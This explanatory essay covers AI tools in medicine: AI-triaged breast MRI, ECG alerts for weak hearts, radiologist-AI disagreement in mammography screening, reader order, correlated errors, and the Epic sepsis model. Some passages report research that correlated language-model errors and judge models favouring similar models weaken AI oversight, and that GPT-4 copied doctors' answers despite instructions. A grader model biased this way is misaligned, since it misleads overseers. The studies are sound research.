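The trial's main outcome was late detection, because finding more cancers does not show that women are better off. Late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The researchers published the result in the *Lancet* on November 30, 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 late detections per 1,000 women in ordinary screening and 4.8 per 1,000 with the extra MRI. With about 650 women in each group, this is about 17 cases against 3. The numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

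The definition of late detection may slightly favour the MRI group. About a quarter of the tumours found by MRI measured 17 mm or more, and three had reached the lymph nodes. Counting those as late would almost certainly have raised the MRI group's figure above 4.8, so the figure seems to cover only cancers found after the scan. A 20 mm tumour would then count as late if the next mammogram found it but not if the MRI did. This probably explains little of the gap between the groups, because most of the gap came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000. Hall gives the equivalent fall in the DENSE trial as 4.1 per 1,000. That figure seems to include only women who had the scan, since the rate among all women offered one fell by 2.5.

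The random assignment shows that MRI helps women with high scores, but not how much the AI adds, because everyone in the randomised groups had a high score. Estimating that requires data on women without high scores. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports just under 3 late detections per 1,000 among women whom the software rated as low risk. In the final count, 7.6% of the women had high scores, slightly more than in the 2024 count. If the low-risk rate applies to all the other women, the software's sensitivity for late cancers was about 42%, and its likelihood ratio was a little under 6.

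This warning is weak compared with the one about the dam. More than 97% of the flagged women in ordinary screening had no late cancer within 27 months, and over half of all late cancers would have occurred in women the software did not flag. The warning is still useful because it narrows the search to a group small enough to scan.

Other hospitals have reasons to be cautious about copying the scheme. The trial took place at one hospital, on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, and three of the researchers had built the software and applied for a patent. The software was still a research tool, not approved for clinical use, when the results were published. Two-thirds of the women invited did not take part, so a programme that sent the same invitations might prevent far fewer late cancers than the number of high scores suggests.

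### When a score is high enough for a scan

The cost of routine mammograms gives a rough idea of what a health service will pay to find a cancer. Swedish screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, or one per 200 mammograms. Salim and colleagues assume that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, so MRI costs no more per cancer found than routine screening if it finds cancer in at least 5% of the women scanned. That 5% is roughly the lower testing threshold.

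| Who is tested, and how | Cancers per 1,000 tests | Cost per cancer, in mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| All women, mammogram | 5 | 200 |
| Extremely dense breasts, MRI | 16.5 | 606 |
| High AI score, MRI | 64.4 | 155 |

Women with high AI scores are above the threshold, while women chosen by breast density are well below it. In 2022 the European Society of Breast Imaging recommended MRI every two to four years for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. Two years later no national programme had adopted the recommendation, which is consistent with density falling below the threshold. Salim and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to the cost.

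However, the AI score is only narrowly above the threshold. With only 36 cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 88 per 1,000, and the low end is below the threshold. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the biopsies and repeat scans.

The 6.4% figure is also an average over everyone above the cut-off. A woman who only just qualifies is probably less likely to have cancer than one with an extreme score, and the threshold should apply to her own probability. The researchers set the cut-off to select the top 8% of women in their earlier data, which controls how many scans the hospital does but does not guarantee that each is worthwhile. Finding the right cut-off would require cancer rates for separate bands of scores, and 36 cancers are too few to divide that way.

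A second MRI scan of the same women would also find fewer cancers than the first, because the first picks up tumours that mammograms have missed over several years. In the DENSE trial, the detection rate in the MRI group fell from 16.5 per 1,000 to 5.8 in the next round. If the rate fell in the same proportion in Stockholm, to about 23 per 1,000, finding each cancer would cost as much as about 440 mammograms. A high AI score may therefore justify one scan but not a scan every two years.

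The case for an MRI is much weaker for women with low scores. Even an MRI that caught every tumour could prevent fewer than 3 late detections per 1,000 of these women, compared with about 21 per 1,000 women with high scores. A cheaper test could justify testing women with lower scores. In BRAID, a British trial that chose 9,361 women by breast density, a shortened MRI and a mammogram with injected contrast dye each found 32 invasive cancers, according to Consultant360.

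Even a very high score or a very suspicious scan almost never justifies skipping the biopsy. Radiologists rated 14 of the Stockholm scans "highly suggestive of malignancy", and 12 of those women had cancer. Operating on all 14 without a biopsy would have meant needless surgery for two women, and a biopsy is much less of a burden than surgery.

### Weak hearts in an electrocardiogram

Doctors measure how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. They measure this with an ultrasound scan. A cardiologist cannot read it from an electrocardiogram, but by 2019 researchers at Mayo Clinic had an AI model that could use electrocardiograms to identify many of the patients with a low ejection fraction.

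They tested the model in a trial called EAGLE, which Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues published in 2021. It covered 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams, and the researchers randomised whole teams so that no doctor would have patients in both groups. The model assessed electrocardiograms from both groups, but only the doctors in one group saw its results. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes the alert as an email suggesting that the doctor consider an ultrasound. If the doctor neither ordered one nor explained why not, more emails followed.

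Doctors who received the alerts diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.01 to 1.61, which barely excludes 1, the value for no effect. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports rates of 19.5% and 14.5% among the patients whom the model flagged.

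Many doctors did not follow the advice, despite reminders. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that 49.6% of flagged patients had an ultrasound when their doctors saw the alert, compared with 38.1% when their doctors did not. Because the model flagged only 6% of patients, the share of all patients who had an ultrasound rose only from 18.2% to 19.2%.

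The same figures suggest that doctors should have ordered more scans. For every 1,000 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 115 extra ultrasounds and about 23 extra diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 40% or less. About 20% of the extra scans therefore found the condition, close to the 22.7% among scans that doctors ordered without seeing an alert. If doctors had scanned the most worrying patients first, the extra scans should have found the condition noticeably less often. The small difference suggests that many of the unscanned patients were also well above the testing threshold. It doesn't prove this, because nobody knows what an ultrasound would have shown in those patients, and some doctors may have had good reasons not to order one.

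An ultrasound of the heart is painless and uses no radiation, so the threshold for ordering one should be much lower than one in five. A positive result is also useful, because drug trials have shown that treating a low ejection fraction slows the progression to heart failure with symptoms. The ultrasound is easier to justify than the breast MRI and finds disease about three times as often.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial among hospital inpatients in Taiwan. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* compares the two trials and finds that alerts increased diagnoses in both. In American primary care, the alerts led doctors to order more ultrasounds for flagged patients. On the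 Taiwanese wards, they mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist, and the ultrasounds that followed found more disease without an overall increase in scanning. The effect of an alert therefore depends partly on who receives it and whether they can consult a specialist.

### Disease that would never have caused harm

Finding a tumour early helps a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that she would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy correctly shows cancer. She may go through surgery, radiation and years of drugs for no benefit, and nobody will find out that the treatment was unnecessary. Her case still counts as a success if screening is judged by the number of cancers found per 1,000 scans.

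More sensitive tests make overdiagnosis more likely, and there is some reason to suspect it in ScreenTrustMRI. When the researchers earlier tried the software on stored mammograms, at most 29 per 1,000 women with scores in the top 8% were found to have cancer within three years. In the trial, MRI found cancer at more than twice that rate. Some of the extra cancers would have come to light later, and women who volunteer for a trial may be at higher risk, but some of the cancers might never have come to light without the MRI.

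The 2026 results give a rough upper limit on how many of the 36 cancers were overdiagnosed. Women offered the MRI had about 14 fewer late detections than the others. Nearly all of those were interval cancers, which by definition had already caused symptoms, so finding them early was not overdiagnosis. That leaves about 22 cancers. The next mammogram would have caught some of them while they were still small, others would have become apparent years later, and the rest never would have. Salim and colleagues argue that the detection was timely because most of the tumours were invasive, and only 5 of the 35 that surgeons had removed were still confined to the milk ducts, a type of cancer for which overdiagnosis is a particular concern. This makes it unlikely that all 22 were harmless, though an invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

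In the worst case, if all 22 cancers were harmless, the 559 MRI scans would have found only 14 cancers worth finding. Each of those would have cost as much as about 400 mammograms, and 22 women would have been treated unnecessarily. Mammography also overdiagnoses, so a fair comparison would raise its figure of 200 mammograms per cancer. Even so, whether the scan is worthwhile could depend on how many of the 22 cancers were dangerous, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

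Other evidence on breast MRI is less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, and so would a test that finds slow-growing tumours early but misses fast-growing ones. ScreenTrustMRI found fewer late cancers, but it counted interval cancers of any size as late, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

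Defenders and critics of screening can agree that a randomised trial would settle the matter if it followed both groups for long enough. If MRI only finds cancers sooner, the group without it will eventually catch up in total diagnoses. If the MRI group still has more after many years, the excess is overdiagnosis. Comparing deaths from breast cancer between the groups would show whether earlier treatment saved lives. Gudmundsson reports that the Swedish researchers want longer follow-up for this reason, and that they have yet to establish whether the scans are cost-effective.

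Following the same 1,315 women for longer will probably not be enough. Even if a fifth of the 17 women with late cancers eventually died of the disease, and MRI would have saved all of them, the difference would be three or four deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. A convincing trial would have to be many times larger. A trial that began in November 2025 will offer MRI to 400 women chosen by another AI model, Mirai, but Syfrah lists it as having a single group. It can measure how many cancers the scans find, but it can't compare the women's later health with that of similar women who had no scan.

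EAGLE counted diagnoses within 90 days, and like the Taiwanese heart trial, it also wasn't designed to show that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. The argument that alerts help patients relies on the earlier drug trials, whose patients may have been sicker than people whose weak heart was found through an alert. EAGLE counted any ejection fraction of 50% or less as a diagnosis. Its alerts led to diagnoses in an extra half a percentage point of patients, about three-fifths of whom had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The others had milder weakness, which treatment probably helps less.

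## When the AI and the human reader disagree

The radiologists in the Swedish MRI trial had concluded only that they could see no cancer, so a high AI score did not contradict them. In other cases, an AI and a person reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and someone has to choose between them before the answer is known. Medicine had this problem long before AI, because doctors also disagree with each other.

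### How often pathologists disagree

Most disputes in breast screening end with a biopsy. A pathologist looks at the tissue under a microscope and classes it as harmless, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues tested how consistently pathologists do this by giving 115 American pathologists 60 slides each, from a set of 240. They compared the answers with a reference diagnosis that three leading specialists had agreed on.

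| Reference diagnosis | Pathologist agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the reference 75.3% of the time. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4 to 10% of biopsies in practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* warns that the choice of difficult slides may have exaggerated the error rate. The rates for each diagnosis are a better guide than the overall rate.

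The specialists did not always agree either. When they read the slides separately, all three gave the same diagnosis for 75% of them, and they settled the rest in meetings. Their first diagnoses matched the final reference 90.3% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. When Elmore and colleagues replaced the reference on 17 disputed slides with the participants' most common diagnosis, the results changed little. They acknowledge, however, that no evidence shows the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' health better than the participants' do. The study therefore measures how often pathologists disagree with expert opinion, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

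Other studies look at biopsies that one hospital has sent to another for a second opinion. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 such specimens with a Brazilian specialist's review. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* examined 93 randomly chosen consultations in Nova Scotia, Canada. In 10 of them (11%), cancer doctors agreed that the difference between the two reports would matter at least moderately for treatment. The doctors often disagreed about how much a difference mattered, so the count also depends on their judgment.

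These rates may not apply to biopsies that nobody refers, because doctors are more likely to refer the ones they find difficult. In the American data, the pathologists said they would want a second opinion on 36% of their readings, and they disagreed with the reference on 37% of those, compared with 18% of the others. A study of only the cases they wanted to refer would have overstated the overall disagreement rate, which was 25%.

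A pathologist's doubt is also an unreliable guide to which cases need a second opinion. Nearly half of the disagreements, about 800 of 1,700, were on slides for which the pathologist did not want one. A colleague consulted only on request would never see those slides, whereas an AI can read every case, including those where the doctor is confident but wrong.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

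In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and this panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 12 screening sites that added an AI system called Vara, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

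The software tags the scans it rates least suspicious, more than half of the total, as normal. It also selects the most suspicious 1.5% for what its makers call a safety net. The radiologist first reads the scan without further help. If the radiologist calls one of these highly suspicious scans normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

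For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the software. Their scans set off the safety net 3,959 times, and in 2,233 of those cases a radiologist who had called the scan normal saw the alert.

| Step | Scans | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 | – |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Panel recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

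About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that is true only if the other radiologist had not flagged the same scan. Their claim is roughly consistent with the overall result. Radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with the software than without it (6.7 versus 5.7), and the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000.

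The study did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, and some used it for the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it. After the correction, the rate was slightly lower with the software, at 37.4 compared with 38.3. The finding that radiologists caught more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the correction. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis may account for some of the increase.

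The opposite disagreement was more common. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans to the panels although the software had tagged them normal. The panels recalled 1,905 of these women (24%), the same share as for the alerts. Only 20 of them had cancer, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for the alerts.

Ignoring the radiologists in such cases would avoid many recalls but miss a few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Recalls would be 15% lower than without AI, while cancer detection would be 16.7% higher instead of 17.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a delayed diagnosis compares with the worry and cost of about 95 recalls. The comparison also leaves out any tumour that both the radiologists and the software missed.

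The same gap in the data makes it unclear whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts. Those rejections spared women needless recalls if few of them had cancer, but lost much of the software's benefit if many did. The researchers planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

### When a panel considers the AI's opinion

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, gave the AI more influence. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A panel discussed every scan that any of the three had flagged, so no single radiologist could dismiss an AI warning.

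Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the panels discussed 5,489 of the 54,991 women and recalled 1,348. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. A flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis about 1% of the time, twice as often as a flag from one radiologist alone, although panels were a third as likely to recall the woman.

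A similar pattern appeared in Germany. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women at one screening unit, with the AI Transpara as the third reader. Their totals let us calculate what happened after each kind of disagreement.

| Who flagged the scan | Panel discussed | Panel recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
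| Only the AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (7%) |
| Only radiologists | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 (3%) |
| Both | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 (33%) |

In both studies, the panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's opinion than on a radiologist's. If they had applied the same standard, recalls would probably have found cancer about equally often whether the AI or a radiologist had raised the suspicion. These averages do not prove that the panels were too strict with the AI. Its flags may include a few obvious cancers and many cases that look very unlikely to be cancer, so recalling more of the women it flagged might have found few additional cancers. The right threshold depends on the chance of cancer in the most suspicious cases that the panels did not recall, which these studies do not measure.

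AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an earlier concern from the Swedish trial that radiologists agreed too readily with the AI when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right. Both can happen if people cannot tell its correct warnings from its incorrect ones. A general instruction to trust the AI more would then lead them to accept more of both.

Counting cancers is also a crude way to compare the AI with the radiologists, because finding one aggressive tumour early may matter more than finding several slow-growing ones. In Lehnen's study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. The 13 cancers the AI missed included four of the aggressive triple-negative type.

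The German and Swedish designs also differ in how much work they create. Using the AI as a third reader at Lehnen's unit raised panel discussions by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 extra discussions for each extra cancer found. In PRAIM, radiologists looked at 11 alerts for each cancer, and most rejected alerts needed no panel time. This doesn't show that alerting a single radiologist is better, because PRAIM's alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, while Transpara flagged 8%, and a panel could also work through a shorter list. The drawback specific to PRAIM's design is that radiologists decide whether to reject alerts that contradict their own judgment.

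### Whether the panels were right to overrule the AI

To judge whether a panel was right not to recall a woman, researchers need to know what later happened to her. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, so they knew who had developed cancer over the next 39 months. Two radiologists or other trained readers had originally judged each scan. The study compared their reading with that of the first reader paired with an AI from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the disputed cases as they would in a clinic.

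The researchers were especially interested in cancers that the original screening had missed. Some were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and others were found at the next screening three years later. The table gives the share of women with these cancers whom at least one reader flagged, and the share whom the pairs then decided to recall.

| Cancer found later | Flagged by either of two people | Flagged by a person or the AI | Recalled after two people | Recalled after a person and the AI |
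|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI more than doubled the share of these cancers that someone flagged, but most of that gain disappeared when people reviewed the flags. A related study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had simulated replacing the second reader with the same AI and predicted a 17.7% rise in cancers detected. When real people settled the disagreements, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

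The pairs wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The AI also flagged 3,124 women who did not, and the pairs rightly overruled it on 2,307 of them, so 96% of their overrulings were right. That does not settle whether they should have overruled it, because an unlikely danger can still justify acting, just as a 16.8% chance of a flaw is enough to justify emptying the dam's reservoir. The relevant figure is the 3.9% chance that a woman had cancer or later developed it when the pair overruled the AI. That is close to the rate among women whom the Swedish and German panels recalled when only radiologists were suspicious.

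Some of the flags in that 3.9% would not have helped the women. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. Doctors who followed up such a mark might have examined healthy tissue and reassured the patient. If the other nine cases were similar, the AI correctly marked at least one cancer in about 53 of its 2,400 overruled flags, or 2.2%. Recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 45 recalls for each cancer the AI had located, and some of those tumours may still have been too small to confirm.

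Sorting the flags better would help more than a rule that always favors the AI or always favors the reader. The AI showed boxes around suspicious areas without any score, so the readers could not tell a borderline flag from an extreme one. It had also marked more false areas on the scans of women with cancer whose flags the readers overruled than on other scans. Three-quarters of these women had an earlier mammogram, which the AI did not use. The readers often said that the earlier image had affected their decision, and in some cases the apparent lack of change may have reassured them.

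The strongest evidence that AI support can reduce later cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and also marked suspicious areas. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive cancers between screenings than with two radiologists and no AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) explain in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the researchers designed the trial to establish that AI-supported reading was no worse. The trial also tested the whole procedure together, so its results don't show what a panel should do when it disagrees with the AI.

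### Which opinion should come first

If a doctor sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, or the AI sees the doctor's, the two opinions are no longer independent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients and asked for possible diagnoses, the evidence for each, a final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model much weaker than those available in late 2026.

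Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered on their own first scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The overall difference between 85% and 82% could have been due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who answered first, consulting the AI improved that part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

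When an AI is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor seems to score at least as well by seeing its answer first as by seeing it after making a judgment. But seeing the answer first is less useful for finding out whether the AI is wrong. In PRAIM, the "normal" tag was visible before the radiologist opened the scan, while the alert appeared only after the radiologist's verdict. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The shorter reading saves time when the tag is right, but a cancer wrongly tagged normal may get less attention than it would have without AI.

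Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's, even though they had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. In a sample of 29 cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where it had not, it included all three of a doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. Most of this complete agreement therefore came from copying, and a doctor who took it as confirmation would have been misled. The analysis was small and the researchers had not planned it in advance, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

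Doctors can also give a separate AI opinion the wrong weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists on chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image and tended to be wrong about the same patients.

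Some doctors do not want the AI to influence their decision. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The experienced ones mostly described using AI to confirm a decision they had already made. They described using it as a real second opinion only in a few unclear cases. An AI opinion has no value for a decision that the doctor will not reconsider, just as the sensor readings had none when they could not change the dam operator's decision. It may still make the doctor more confident, which is harmful if the decision is wrong.

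The safest procedure is for the person and the AI to each record an opinion before seeing the other's. They can then compare their reasons, and someone can reconsider the case. This takes longer than letting the AI go first, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the first opinion is hard to check.

### Agreement between readers who make the same mistakes

Radiologists and an AI can make correlated errors even when they form their opinions separately, because some harmless tissue looks like cancer to both. In Lehnen's unit, the AI flagged 102 women with cancer, and at least one radiologist also flagged 92 of them (90%). A radiologist also flagged 270 (24%) of the 1,121 women whom the AI flagged but who had no cancer diagnosis. Radiologists flagged only 8.5% of all women without cancer, so they were almost three times as likely to raise a false alarm where the AI had raised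 one as they were overall.

When the AI and a radiologist both flagged a scan, the woman had cancer 25% of the time. Someone who knew how accurate each was but assumed that their mistakes were independent would have expected 49%, almost double the actual rate. The mistakes were not independent, even though one reader was software and the others were people.

A second AI might offer another opinion more cheaply. Suppose the dam's operator has one from a different company assess the same sensor data. Like the first, it warns of 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm at 4% of sound dams. If its mistakes are independent of the first AI's, a second warning multiplies the odds of a flaw by another 20, from 20:99 to 400:99, which raises the probability from 16.8% to 80%.

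Now suppose that the second AI repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms and confirms 90% of its true warnings, which is possible without any change in its overall error rates. Agreement is now only 1.5 times as likely for a flawed dam as for a sound one (90% divided by 60%). The odds of a flaw rise to 30 to 99, a probability of 23%.

| The second AI's mistakes | Probability of a flaw if it also warns | Probability if it does not warn |
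|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first AI's | 80%: empty at once | 4.0%: drill first |
| Often the same as the first AI's | 23%: drill first | 4.8%: drill first |

Drilling first is the best choice when the probability is between 1.2% and 28.6%, as long as the dam is unlikely to fail in the meantime. Consulting an independent second AI would save an average of $12.1 million per first warning, because the operator would empty the reservoir without drilling if the second AI agreed. Consulting the AI with correlated errors would save nothing, because the operator would drill whatever it reported. If the operator mistook its agreement for independent confirmation and emptied the reservoir at once, that would cost an average of $7.4 million more than drilling.

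If the second reader confirms 90% of true warnings, agreement justifies emptying the reservoir only when that reader repeats less than about 45% of false alarms. Above that, the operator should still drill. A second reader who repeated only 24% of false alarms, like the German radiologists, would raise the probability that the warning is true to 43%. So the second opinion does not need to be fully independent, but the operator needs to know roughly how much the mistakes overlap.

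Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer or with the same design. Many of the models tested were modified versions of a few base models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. But the more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

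*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models used to grade others also gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies tested models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their exact figures may be out of date, but they still give reason to doubt that a newer or more accurate model will provide a more independent opinion.

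The 60% from the test questions cannot simply replace the 60% in the dam example, because with only two possible answers, two systems that are both wrong about a dam always agree. The operator needs to know how often they are wrong about the same dams. Separate accuracy tests don't measure this, so the operator has to run both systems on the same past cases. On 1,000 sound dams, the first AI would raise about 40 false alarms, and the operator could count how many the second repeated. On only 100 sound dams, it would raise about four, too few to tell whether the true rate of repeated false alarms is above or below 45%.

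Asking the first AI again, or several copies of it, would mostly measure how consistent it is. A second AI should not see the first one's warning, since it might copy the conclusion, as GPT-4 copied the doctors' diagnoses. Having two AIs argue over the warning is a different method, mainly relevant when one of them may be trying to mislead.

Giving the second system different evidence would help more. If a faulty pressure sensor caused the first warning, every system that reads the same sensor may make the same mistake. A satellite survey of ground movement would not depend on that sensor, so agreement from a system that used only the survey would count for more, even if that system was less accurate.

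## Sepsis alarms that call for treatment before the diagnosis is certain

Doctors who receive a sepsis alarm have hours to act, whereas a panel that disagrees about a mammogram can take days. The main laboratory test for sepsis often takes longer than the doctors have. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, almost a third of all deaths worldwide.

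The early signs of sepsis include fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing, which many other conditions also cause. Popular Science gives the example of a patient with a broken arm, whose racing heart and quick breathing could set off a simple alarm. Doctors test for the infection itself by having a laboratory try to grow bacteria from the patient's blood. These blood cultures are slow and miss many infections, so a negative result does not rule out sepsis.

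Meanwhile the patient may be getting worse. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortality increases by 4% for each hour that treatment is late. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that survival falls by up to 8% per hour. Such estimates usually come from comparing patients who got treatment sooner with patients who got it later, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

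A rough calculation shows why doctors often treat first. Suppose that 10% of patients with sepsis die if they get antibiotics at once, that each hour of delay raises that risk by a relative 4%, and that one alarm in five is true. Waiting six hours would then cause about 5 extra deaths per 1,000 alarms, while treating everyone at once would give 800 people antibiotics they did not need. The drugs can cause allergic reactions and bowel infections, and heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. But a course is fairly cheap, and doctors can start it while the laboratory runs tests, then stop it if the results suggest the patient doesn't need it. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a trial of reminders about patients with suspected sepsis, about a third of the patients came off antibiotics early, and cultures found nothing in more than two-thirds.

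### An alarm that repeated doctors' suspicions

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

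The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the stays with an alarm, 12% involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). Since the model also raised an alarm in 17% of stays without sepsis, an alarm only about doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

The benefit to patients was smaller still, because doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 patients. At most one alarm in 38 could therefore have sped up late treatment.

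Epic disputed the findings. It said the researchers had set the alarm to go off too easily, and pointed to a smaller South Carolina study that associated the model with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed even more. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who considered Epic's analysis correct under the company's definition, but thought that this definition, which relied on billing codes, was not the one that matters to patients.

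A later study of 77,000 patients suggests that much of the model's apparent skill came from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that some of the data in a patient's record appear only after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages seem to be ranking scores, for which guessing would give 50%.

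### Patients whose doctors answered quickly

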